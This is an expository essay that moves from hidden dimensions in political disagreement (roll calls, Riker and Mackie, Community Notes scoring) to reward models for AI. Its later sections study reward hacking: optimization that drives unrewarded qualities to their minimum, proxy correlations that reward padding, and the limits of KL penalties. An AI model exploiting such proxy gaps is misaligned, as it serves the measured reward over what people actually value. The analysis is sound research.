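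Without the added votes, the two parties appeared as far apart on civil rights in 2009 as in 1877. With them, the distance between the party medians in 2009 was only 40% of what it had been in 1877, and the whole dispute took place in what had once been the liberal half of the space. The second result is much more plausible historically, but it depends on the researchers' judgment about which laws are comparable. That judgment is harder to make for a law from 1890 and one from 1990 than for two versions of the Voting Rights Act.

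### Immigration and European integration

Political scientists disagree about whether a new axis has appeared in western European politics or an old one has changed its content. Hanspeter Kriesi and colleagues studied election campaigns in six countries and argued in 2006 that parties still competed on an economic axis and a cultural axis in the 1990s, as they had in the 1970s. In their account, globalization had created winners and losers, whose disputes over immigration and European integration increasingly defined the cultural axis.

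Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in 2018 that these disputes are a new cleavage, a deep and lasting social division like those that once formed around religion and class. In their account, established parties found it hard to change position, so politics changed mainly through the growth of parties outside the mainstream, with radical-right parties on one side and green parties often on the other.

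The two accounts agree on much of what has happened. They differ partly on what counts as new, which can't be settled with a spatial model alone. If a party's position on abortion or religion in the 1970s predicted its later position on immigration, the new issue would fit on the old axis. If it didn't, and new parties formed around immigration, a separate axis would describe the change better. Both can happen in the same country, because an established party's position on immigration may follow its old cultural position while a new party combines positions differently.

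In the Chapel Hill surveys, party positions on economics and European integration were still unrelated in 2024, so the economic axis had not absorbed the newer issue. Positions on integration and immigration became more correlated, mostly by 2019, which looks like two issues gradually joining a common axis. But both accounts predict such an increase, so the surveys do not show which is right.

### Who raises a new issue?

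Losing politicians have the most obvious reason to introduce a new dimension. In 1960 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that politics is largely a contest over which conflict will matter, because replacing one conflict with another changes who is on the winning side.

Suppose two parties compete on economics, and one has 40% of voters while the other has 60%. The smaller party raises a second issue that wins over 25 percentage points of its opponent's support but drives away five of its own. It now has 60% of the vote, even though nobody has changed their mind about economics. The strategy works only if the issue divides the opponent's voters more than the party's own, and if voters care enough about it to change sides.

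William Riker based a theory of political change on this idea. According to *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* (Nurmi, 1983), Riker saw instability, strategic voting and agenda manipulation as pervasive in politics. With more than one dimension, a majority can usually form against any outcome, so a skilful loser can look for the issue that unites that majority.

Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt apply similar reasoning to Europe in their 2020 book *Political Entrepreneurs*. They argue that parties without experience of government gain by raising issues that divide the voters of the established parties, such as European integration. The established parties have good reasons to avoid these issues, so the issues can stay largely out of party competition even when voters disagree about them.

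Losing politicians can sometimes bring an existing conflict into a bill that divides members differently, instead of raising an issue new to the political system. In 1884, Republicans nearly killed a railroad bill in the Democratic House by proposing an amendment on racial discrimination. Civil rights votes in that House already followed the main axis, with a PRE of 0.78, whereas railroad votes followed a mixture of two axes.

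Events can also force an issue onto the agenda, but even a large event may leave the dimensions unchanged. The Great Depression brought many more liberals into Congress without a sharp break in voting patterns. Poole and Rosenthal found that the political upheaval of the 1890s likewise moved the balance of power along an existing axis. Changes in the electorate can also add a dimension or help remove one. The registration of black voters in the South in the 1960s brought in people whose interests southern politicians had long been able to ignore, and these new voters helped to end the separate racial axis.

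### Riker and Mackie on slavery

Riker's most ambitious example was slavery, which Mackie (2003) re-examined in detail in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*. In Mackie's summary of Riker's account, Democratic leaders kept slavery off the agenda with the Missouri Compromise of 1820. Politics then revolved around economics, with a mainly agrarian Democratic coalition opposing the Whigs' commercial one. Northern Whigs were on the weaker side and wanted an issue that would split the Democrats. Riker thought they found it in slavery, and he interpreted the Wilmot Proviso of 1846 and Lincoln's election in 1860 as attempts to create a majority cycle.

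The Wilmot Proviso was an amendment to ban slavery in land that the United States hoped to acquire from Mexico. Riker claimed that House majorities formed a cycle among three options: no money for the acquisition, money without the ban, and money with it. Mackie replies that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record, and that correcting the error removes the cycle. In his account, the spending bill initially failed because of "mischiefs and blunders". Mackie also notes that northern Democrats proposed the amendment, which fits poorly with the theory that northern Whigs introduced the issue to divide the Democrats.

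Riker estimated how voters in 1860 would have ranked the four presidential candidates. He concluded that there was a cycle among the top three and that different voting rules would have produced different winners. But in *Antebellum politics concluded* (2009), Mackie finds that Stephen Douglas, the northern Democrat, wins under five rules, including pairwise majority votes, the Borda count and a runoff. Four of the five also give the same full ranking, with Lincoln second.

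Lincoln won because the electoral system counted only first choices, state by state. Many voters preferred Douglas to Lincoln but voted for someone else, so this preference had no effect. Mackie therefore attributes the problem to that particular system, whereas Riker saw evidence that majority preferences themselves were incoherent. Both had to infer voters' full rankings, because each voter in 1860 chose only one candidate.

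In *New dimensions* (2003), Mackie extends the criticism to Riker's other cases. He argues that cycles are rare in theory and in practice, and that later research has refuted almost every published example. To support his broader claims, Riker would have to show that manipulation is frequent, harmful and impossible to remedy.

Mackie has the stronger argument about cycles. But slavery could divide both parties without producing a cycle, and the roll calls show that it did. They also conflict with the claim that leaders had suppressed the issue since 1820. The House held 70 votes on slavery in 1835–36 alone, ten years before the Wilmot Proviso. Strategic politicians could use the disagreement over slavery without having created it, and the pressure did not come only from ambitious Whigs. Abolitionists founded the Liberty Party in 1840, used its votes to influence close northern elections,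 and helped create the larger Free Soil Party in 1848.

### New members or changed minds?

A legislature's positions can change because members change their minds (conversion) or because different people take their seats (replacement). In Congress, replacement has usually mattered more. Poole and Rosenthal allowed each long-serving member's position to move steadily over time and found that such movement had declined since the Civil War. It rose somewhat during the 1890s and after the Depression, but almost disappeared after the Second World War.

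One exception was Senator Richard Schweiker, who moved from a weakly liberal position to a strongly conservative one after Ronald Reagan chose him as a running mate in 1976. But most members have reasons to stay where they are. Voters may distrust a politician who seems unpredictable, and a consistent reputation helps attract donors.

Much of the change in the cases above came from new politicians and parties replacing old ones. By the elections of 1856, Republicans had almost completely replaced the Whigs. Southern Democrats who entered Congress before the main civil rights laws of the 1960s tended to be more conservative than those who entered afterwards, so race became part of the main axis largely as the older group left. Hooghe and Marks describe a comparable process in Europe, where new parties grew while established ones changed relatively little.

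The evidence for replacement has limits. Positions in a spatial model are relative, so if all members changed their minds in the same direction, none would appear to move. Growing support for black Americans' voting rights may partly have been such a change. Bateman and colleagues assume that each member's position is constant, so in their main results any change in a party's position must come from replacement. They acknowledge that conversion occurred, and attribute many of the 358 votes that contradicted their reasoning to long-serving members who had changed their minds.

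Elections bring in new legislators, but a company's pool of raters changes only when the company recruits, and it may prefer experienced raters whose judgments match those of their colleagues. If a new disagreement spreads mainly through new people, as it often has in politics, a stable pool could keep producing consistent ratings while becoming less and less like the public.

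## What does a working one-dimensional rating system miss?

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to the public only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X works out who usually disagrees by placing every rater and note on a single axis. It also releases the ratings, so outside researchers can refit the model with more axes. Doing so reveals a second kind of disagreement, possibly about trust in institutions, that the single axis mostly misses.

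### How the formula rewards agreement across camps

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model, which the designers built for a pilot version of the system with that name. It codes "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = global level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

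The global level reflects how often raters approve of notes in general, and leniency reflects how often a particular rater does. The product of the rater's and the note's positions is positive when they are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. Recommender systems use this kind of formula to show people things they will like. Community Notes instead uses the product to account for one-sided approval, and publishes a note if its helpfulness term is at least 0.40. *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023) says the positions capture whatever makes some users like a note and others dislike it, so the helpfulness term measures what everyone likes.

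The absorption depends on how X fits the model. X minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on positions (0.15 against 0.03). The fit therefore uses positions to explain ratings wherever it can.

Suppose ten raters all call a note helpful, and the global level and leniency already predict 0.5 for each of them. The note's position and helpfulness must then account for the other 0.5. If all ten raters are at +1, the solution with the smallest penalty gives the note a position of 0.42 and a helpfulness of 0.08. If five are at +1 and five at −1, any position other than zero would improve the predictions for one group and worsen them for the other. The position therefore stays at zero, helpfulness rises to 0.49, and X publishes the note, even though it has the same number of favourable ratings as in the first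 case.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the results on Twitter users who were not contributors. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes selected by the model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by an earlier rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Republicans rated the model's selections about ten percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Democrats about three points more. The designers also used this survey to choose between algorithms, which may have made the chosen one look better than it was. A new survey in April 2022 found a reduction of 26%, although it also included notes that scored below the publication threshold.

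### Why X uses one axis

The designers chose one axis because they had little data. After removing notes and raters with very few ratings, they had 124,241 ratings of 7,088 notes. Adding a second axis reduced held-out error only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add axes as the number of contributors grew.

The original system's filter on raters may also have hidden other disagreements. After a first round of scoring, the system dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar filter on authors, this removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. Someone who disagreed with others along a second axis would often have disagreed with the provisional outcome, so the filter could have removed some of the evidence for that axis. Hiring only AI raters who agree with the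 researchers carries the same risk.

In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that the axis comes purely from people's rating histories. Nothing in the formula makes it political. They also accept that X will show no note when people who have disagreed in the past cannot agree on one. They think a correct note that many readers consider biased may inform nobody and could reduce trust in the whole system.

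X has since added models for particular topics and groups of contributors. Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) explains that narrower models capture viewpoints better on some topics. X first assigns posts to a topic using a short list of terms, such as the names of footballers, and a classifier then finds more. The topic model applies the original formula only to notes on those posts. It can hold a note back but cannot publish one that the main models have rejected. X will not show a note if its helpfulness within the topic is below 0.25 or its position is more than 0.5 from zero. This rule applies only if the note has at least five raters on each side of the topic's axis. In March 2025, Community Notes began giving notes more time to collect ratings when the topic model had too few for a confident result.

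The group models do the same for sets of contributors that X defines by region, country or language. Community Notes' *mf_group_scorer.py* provides for 14 of them. With these additions, the axis can differ between topics and groups. On vaccine notes, for example, a topic model could learn an axis that had more to do with trust in doctors than with party. But each model still has only one axis, and at most one topic model scores any given note, according to Community Notes' *mf_topic_scorer.py*. If a topic divides people in two unrelated ways, its model has the same limitation as the main one.

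### The axis follows the main political divide

X developed the system in the United States and then extended it to countries whose politics may be structured differently. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined what the axis measures in 13 of these countries. They estimated the political positions of X accounts from the members of parliament each account follows, and compared these estimates with the fitted positions of notes on the accounts' posts.

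The two sets of positions matched well. If we pick one note from each side of the Community Notes axis and order them by the political positions of the accounts whose posts they address, the order is right about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of the axis, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members were on the other.

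In some countries, especially Japan and Brazil, the axis reflected how critical people were of elites and institutions as well as whether they leaned left or right. It is therefore best understood as the main political divide in each country.

Because X publishes notes that people on both sides of this line support, it publishes a smaller share of the notes on subjects that divide them most. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X published 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. The gaps were smaller for elections in the United Kingdom (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%). X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation.

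Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this systematic under-moderation, and it follows from the design. But a low publication rate doesn't show how many of the unpublished election notes were accurate. Partisans may also write worse notes during a campaign, and the comparison cannot separate any drop in quality from the effect of the rule.

### Refitting the ratings with a second axis

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one axis is enough. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, about 1,700 times as many ratings as the designers had used. They gave each rater and note two positions instead of one, and measured how well the model predicted ratings left out of the fit.

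The table shows the typical size of the prediction error on the scale from 0 to 1. The first two rows use public data from June and July 2026. X's July release was much smaller than the June one, with 55.7 million usable ratings. X withdrew the June file before the researchers could test a third axis on it. The last two rows come from a separate test on topics left out when fitting raters' positions.

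| Ratings predicted | No axis | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All topics, June data | 0.376 | 0.294 | 0.278 | – |
| All topics, July data | 0.377 | 0.309 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| COVID and vaccines, left out | 0.384 | 0.335 | 0.271 | – |
| Ukraine and Russia, left out | 0.383 | 0.352 | 0.282 | – |

In the July data, the second axis reduced the error by a further 6%, about a quarter of the improvement from the first axis. The third axis reduced it by only 0.3%. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, two axes predicted no better than none, so the improvement does not come simply from fitting more parameters.

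Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the second axis reflects a difference between people or only the subject of a note. They estimated raters' positions from notes on eight topics, leaving out all notes about COVID or Ukraine. They then fixed those positions, used half of the ratings on each omitted topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half. Adding the second axis reduced the error more than adding the first had, and the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the second-axis positions among the raters. A rater's second position, learned from subjects such as guns, elections and cryptocurrency, therefore helps predict how that person will judge a note about vaccines. Neither the note's subject nor how controversial it is can explain this, because the model has to predict which raters will like the note.

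### What the second axis might be

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left versus right, because subjects such as immigration and elections divide raters strongly along it. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, established news outlets and official statistics. Notes on Ukraine and COVID are on average the furthest from zero on this second axis, while notes on immigration and cryptocurrency are close to zero.

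Raters with at least 50 ratings form two camps on the first axis but are spread continuously along the second. Note authors' positions correlate with those of the notes they write, at 0.54 on the first axis and 0.36 on the second. This suggests that the second axis describes a lasting difference between people, although part of the correlation could arise because authors tend to write and rate notes on the same subjects.

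The evidence that a second axis exists is stronger than the evidence that it reflects trust in institutions. Nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions. The researchers sorted notes into topics using mainly English keywords, which left 79% of the notes without a topic. A second dimension did carry over to topics left out of the fit, but it was not clearly the same as the second axis in the main analysis, because it correlated about equally strongly with both main axes (0.26 in absolute value).

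Other differences between raters may also contribute to the second axis. Leniency and distance from the political centre together account for 9.6% of the variation along this axis among raters with at least 50 ratings. X's regional and language groups account for 7.1%. These factors leave most of the variation unexplained, but they account for enough of it to make "trust in institutions" a provisional label.

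The most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings, so both axes may describe disagreements among these raters better than disagreements among contributors in general.

### Notes that cross one divide but not the other

Andreou and Sirivianos examined what happens to notes that divide raters only on the second axis. They took the fifth of notes that divided raters least along the political axis, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the fifth of these notes closest to zero and 11.7% of the fifth furthest away.

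The minimum of 100 ratings matters because notes that divide raters on the second axis attract fewer ratings, and X rarely publishes a note that has few ratings. With no minimum, the publication rate fell from 45.8% to 2.7%, a 17-fold difference. Requiring 100 ratings reduced the difference to about sixfold, but a gap remained at every threshold tested.

X would still not publish these notes under its present rule if its model had two axes. As disagreement on the second axis grows, the notes' fitted helpfulness falls about as much in both models, from 0.79 to 0.58 with one axis and from 0.80 to 0.56 with two. (These scores are not on the same scale as X's threshold of 0.40.)

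For example, suppose that four raters are on the left and four are on the right, and that two on each side trust institutions and two don't. The four trusting raters call a note helpful and the other four call it unhelpful. If the global level and leniency again predict 0.5, a one-axis model gives the note a helpfulness of 0 and a position of 0, so it looks like a mediocre note that nobody feels strongly about. A two-axis model also gives it a helpfulness of 0, but a position of about 0.5 on the second axis. Both models lead to the same decision, but only the second shows that the raters split over trust in institutions. Knowing this, the note's author might keep the text and look for a source that distrustful readers accept.

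A missing axis can change the decision when all the raters are at the same end of it. In the earlier example, five raters on each political side called a note helpful, and X published it with a score of 0.49. If all ten trusted institutions, a two-axis model given this information would attribute most of their approval to the second axis and reduce the score to 0.08. X's model has no second axis, so it would count their approval as agreement between opponents.

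Adding a second axis still leaves a choice of rule for publishing notes. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the current system, while accepting agreement across either one would be more permissive, but they don't choose between the two. Some of the unpublished notes may simply be less helpful, and support from people at one end of the second axis doesn't make a note accurate.

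Too few raters can lower the publication rate of a group of notes, just as a missing axis can. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The Greek notes had a median of only 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and adjusting for the number of ratings raises their estimated publication rate to 11.7%. The shortage of ratings therefore explains the gap without the second axis, even though the Greek notes were more divisive than average on that axis and less politically divisive.

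### How the two studies fit together

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's axis matches the main political divide, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that this divide is not the only one. These findings can both be true because the first study compared X's single position for each note with outside measures of politics. Even a close match would not show whether adding a second position would improve the predictions.

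The partial match with anti-elite attitudes in Japan and Brazil connects the two findings. When two disagreements are related, the best single axis can mix them. Andreou and Sirivianos see the match as a sign that X's model compresses the second axis into the first. The compression is slight in their worldwide data, where a note's distance from zero on the second axis accounts for only 2% of the variation in its distance from zero on a single fitted axis. It may be stronger in particular countries, but neither study fitted a two-axis model to each country separately.

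Both studies also find that X publishes fewer notes that divide its raters, whatever the divide. A note that splits left from right gets a position far from zero, so anyone examining the model can see why it wasn't published. A note that splits people by their trust in institutions usually gets a low helpfulness score and an unremarkable position.

### What carries over to reward models

The formula closely resembles some of the reward models for AI feedback. Reward Basis Decomposition also separates what raters share from what is particular to each. A developer could train an AI model on the shared part alone, as X uses only the helpfulness term. This would reward responses that people with opposing views both like.

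*Supernotes* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes many candidate notes and a second model, trained on millions of past ratings, predicts how a random jury of raters would judge each one. The Community Notes formula then combines these predictions into a score. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposes a more limited role for AI, in which both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. Both designs measure agreement only between the camps that the model's axis distinguishes. A response that appealed to people on the left and the right, but only to those who trust institutions, could still score as though it had general support.

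The size of the second axis is less likely to carry over. On X, giving raters positions on one axis reduced prediction error by 18%, whereas individual terms added almost nothing for the Community Alignment raters. One reason may be that X's contributors choose what to rate. Wojcik and colleagues cite research finding that contributors in the pilot tended to pick notes written from the opposing political side, which brings disagreement into the data. People hired to compare AI responses usually judge whatever the developer gives them.

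X also has far more data for each person and each text. The June dataset averages about 200 ratings per rater and 91 per note, so the model can fit a separate position for every note without using its text. A reward model usually has too few judgments of each response to do this, so it has to rely on embeddings that may not encode what divides people.

X and chatbot developers also use scores for different purposes. X shows a note only if its score meets a threshold, and about nine in ten notes are not shown. A chatbot normally has to answer, and its developer uses the scores to change what it writes. Agreement between opponents also makes more sense as a standard for factual corrections than for personal requests, where the reply that both sides accept may be nobody's first choice.

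## What does a trained reward model do when a missing dimension starts to matter?

When people begin to disagree about something that a reward model's axes do not measure, the model keeps scoring responses and placing raters on those axes as before. For example, a model whose only axis runs from brief to detailed responses would keep using that axis alone even if its raters started to disagree about whether responses should have a religious tone.

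### Real disagreement looks like noise

Two replies are equally detailed, but one is religious and the other secular. They have the same coordinate on the model's axis, detail, so the model predicts a 50:50 choice. But half the raters choose the religious reply 88% of the time and the other half choose the secular one equally often, which corresponds to a two-point difference between each rater's rewards for the two replies. A model with the missing axis could predict 88% of these choices, compared with 50% for the existing model. The existing model would predict 50:50 even if nine in ten raters wanted the religious reply, because its score doesn't depend on whether a reply is religious or secular.

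The missing axis also distorts the model's estimates of tastes it can represent. Suppose that detail alone gives the more detailed reply a one-point advantage, so raters choose it 73% of the time. In new comparisons, tone adds two points to that advantage half the time and subtracts two points the other half. Raters now choose the detailed reply 95% of the time when tone favors it and 27% when tone counts against it, or 61% overall. A model retrained on these data without a tone axis estimates the advantage of detail at 0.45 points instead of 1, so raters seem to care less about detail even though their taste for it hasn't changed.

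Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed groups of raters in the PRISM data. A single direction shared by all raters predicted about 57% of these groups' choices, while a separate direction for each rater predicted about 88%. The experimental evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from planted disagreements like this one. The shrinking of the other estimates follows mathematically from the logistic model.

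### A correlated axis absorbs the missing effect

Detailed replies often cite more sources. Suppose that detail and sourcing each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that raters' true reward is detail plus half of sourcing. If a linear model measures only detail, its best-fitting weight is

1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4

Each extra unit of detail brings an average of 0.8 units of sourcing, and the model credits detail with both.

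This error is very hard to notice while the correlation lasts. The fitted score accounts for 96% of the variation in the true reward and, if both qualities follow a bell curve, ranks 93% of response pairs correctly. If language models then learn to write long replies without sources and the correlation disappears, these figures fall to 80% and 85%.

With only one axis, a weight of 1.4 instead of 1 makes the model overconfident but does not change how it orders responses. The order changes when detail competes with another quality that the model measures. Suppose the model also measures warmth and correctly gives it a weight of 1. An edit that adds one unit of detail, removes 1.2 units of warmth and leaves the sources unchanged makes the reply worse by 0.2 points. The model scores it as 0.2 points better, so training encourages the edit.

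Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn that leaving out any cause of people's preferences produces this kind of error, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. To test what happens when a correlation breaks, they took AI responses already scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated raters who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters. They trained reward models on sets of responses in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, then tested each model on new responses, some with the same correlation as in training and some with a negative one.

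| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

Accuracy fell by 4.8 points even without a correlation in training, so the correlation explains only part of the larger losses. But strong correlations are realistic, since the two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset. The models had the whole text as input, so neither quality was strictly missing, but the training data contained too few responses that scored high on one quality and low on the other. The experiment therefore confirms that a reward model becomes less accurate when a correlation in its training data no longer holds, but the weight of 1.4 comes from algebra.

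Raters and prompts can be entangled in the same way. In a second experiment, half the comparisons came from simulated raters who judged helpfulness and half from simulated raters who judged harmlessness. When each group judged only its own type of prompt in training, all three models scored just below 55% accuracy at predicting its judgments on the other type, even though they were given each rater's goal. Accuracy improved when the training data mixed prompt types and goals.

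A reward model also shifts weight onto a quality's correlates when one of its axes measures that quality poorly. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), preferences depended only on content quality, but the reward model saw a noisy measure of that quality and the response's length, which was correlated with it. The model gave length a positive weight, so padding a response raised its reward. Correcting for length alone may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated features, so that training pressure moves to the ones left uncorrected.

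### Optimisation can sacrifice what the reward leaves out

Training a language model on a reward that omits a quality can remove that quality from its responses. Suppose a reply has 10 units of space to divide between two qualities, and its value is the square root of the first amount plus the square root of the second. An even split gives a value of 4.47. If the reward covers only the first quality, giving that quality all 10 units maximizes the reward but lowers the value to 3.16. The second quality disappears because giving it space would leave less for the first.

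Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They make four main assumptions:

- People's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute they care about.
- Each attribute has a minimum, and a continuous constraint makes the attributes compete for limited resources.
- The reward is continuous and increases with every attribute it covers, but it covers only some of those that people care about.
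- The optimiser keeps going until the reward is as high as it can be.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could take a little more from it to increase a rewarded attribute.

That outcome need not be terrible, and a second theorem identifies when it is. The theorem requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Full optimisation then ends with utility below any level we name, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee. It holds, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums over attributes, the benefit of increasing each attribute relative to the resources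 needed declines towards zero, and those resources never become negligible. In the square-root example, the second quality can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 29%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender system as an example. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. If the system starts with 1 unit of each rewarded attribute and 7 of each omitted one, total utility is 16. As the system shifts resources from the omitted attributes to the rewarded ones, keeping each pair equal, utility rises to 20 when all four amounts are 5. It then falls to 14.1 when each rewarded attribute has 7.07 units and the others have none. The early rise in utility is therefore not evidence that the reward includes everything the designers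 care about.

These theorems fit some reward models better than others. Detail and warmth compete for space in a short reply, but a religious tone may take up no extra room, so optimisation might leave it to chance rather than eliminate it. In an ideal-point model, adding detail beyond the ideal amount lowers the reward, so there is no reason to keep taking space from other qualities. A linear reward has no such limit. Giving each rater an individual reward doesn't help, because every individual reward comes from the same incomplete basis. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also records a concern about how well the results apply to real settings.

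Simulations show the predicted kind of loss. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a system to set restrictions during a simulated pandemic, using a reward that left out the political cost of some decisions. The true reward, which included this cost, fell from −12.26 under the original policy to −29.57. They also trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward, which fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The second experiment is closer to ordinary chatbot training, but its two reward models did not differ by a known missing dimension.

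### How a penalty for change limits the damage

The square-root example also shows why it helps to penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model divides the 10 units as (1, 9) in 49.5% of replies, (5, 5) in another 49.5%, and (10, 0) in 1%. The reward is the square root of the first amount. As before, a smaller β means a stronger penalty.

| β | Share of (1, 9) | Share of (5, 5) | Share of (10, 0) | Average reward | Average true value |
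| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 1.63 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 22% | 75% | 4% | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 7% | 82% | 11% | 2.25 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 3.16 | 3.17 |

Moderate training improves the replies, because it mostly replaces (1, 9) replies with (5, 5) replies. Harder training leads to the rare replies that do well on the first quality but badly on the second. The average reward rises throughout, so the developer can't tell from the reward when to stop.

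Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on this effect. Let r be the correlation between the fitted reward and the true one across the original model's responses, and measure improvements in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (fitted improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new model has moved. It is 1, for example, if training doubles the probability of half the responses and eliminates the rest. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a fitted improvement of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement of at least half of one. If the same fitted improvement requires χ² = 4, the bound no longer guarantees any true improvement.

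A new dimension lowers the correlation r without changing the reward model. Suppose raters who cared only about detail begin to care half as much about another quality, which is equally variable and uncorrelated with detail in the original responses. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.89. The bound requires a penalty strength proportional to √(1 − r²), a rule that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates. The required strength therefore rises from zero to 0.45 standard deviations of the fitted reward, and a penalty chosen before the change may be too weak after it.

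In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the standard penalty, based on KL divergence, raised the true reward slightly, from the original 16.37 to 16.81. A penalty based on χ², which punishes large departures more severely, raised it to 16.94. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalty achieved −10.24, a modest improvement on the original −12.26, while training on the complete reward achieved −2.65. The penalties prevented the collapse but produced only a small part of the improvement possible with the complete reward.

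*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows theoretically that KL penalties can also fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. A language model can then earn an extremely high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works better.

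A penalty of this kind cannot add a quality that the original model lacks. If that model replies in a religious tone 1% of the time and the reward ignores tone, training leaves the share at 1%, unless tone correlates with something the reward measures.

### New raters get the wrong position

Suppose newcomers care only about religious tone and choose the religious reply 88% of the time. The developer keeps the level-of-detail axis fixed and uses the newcomers' choices between a brief reply at 0 and a detailed one at 1 to place them on it. If the religious reply is the brief one in half of the pairs, they choose the brief reply half the time. The model therefore places them at 0.5, the same position as people who want a medium amount of detail.

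If the religious reply is the brief one in 80% of the pairs, these people choose the brief reply 73% of the time. The model places them at about 0.01, so they appear to prefer brevity more strongly than an existing group at 0.2. It will recommend a short secular reply to them, though they would much rather have a long religious one.

More comparisons of the same kind make the estimate of the newcomer's position more precise, but they do not correct this mistake. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.04, yet the estimate can still misrepresent what the newcomer wants.

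The rule for calculating weights can also hide the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* gives more weight to the shared components nearer to a newcomer. The weights always add to one, and they depend only on differences between the squared distances. With two components and the rule's scale parameter set to 1, a newcomer at squared distances of 0 and 1 gets weights of 73% and 27%. A newcomer at 100 and 101 gets the same weights, although neither component describes that person well.

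These misplacements follow from the models' equations, but no one has yet tested them experimentally with a known missing dimension. Eldagla and colleagues fitted weights for real newcomers in a frozen basis, and even with 50 comparisons per newcomer, the individual weights were no better than the population's. However, the newcomers came from the same dataset as the original raters, and nothing indicates that they cared about anything new.

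### Tests on people unlike the training raters

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained two transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a person's reward from a list of that person's choices. One was a simplified transformer with linear attention, and the other was GPT-2, a small language model. The simulated people in training came from two clusters of preferences. The researchers then tested the models on people from a third cluster, deliberately unlike the first two.

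Sun and colleagues also used real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, and held out some of these people as a new group. The table gives the results for 16 example choices per person in the food data.

| Data and model | Information used | Familiar preferences | Unfamiliar preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, linear attention | Choices | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | Choices | 92.5% | 69.4% |
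| Simulated, linear attention | Choices and response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | Choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | Choices | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | Choices and response times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

With choices alone, accuracy fell by 15 to 23 points on unfamiliar simulated people, but by only about four points on real people, whose tastes probably differed less from those of the training group. Response times helped because they give some indication of how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong one.

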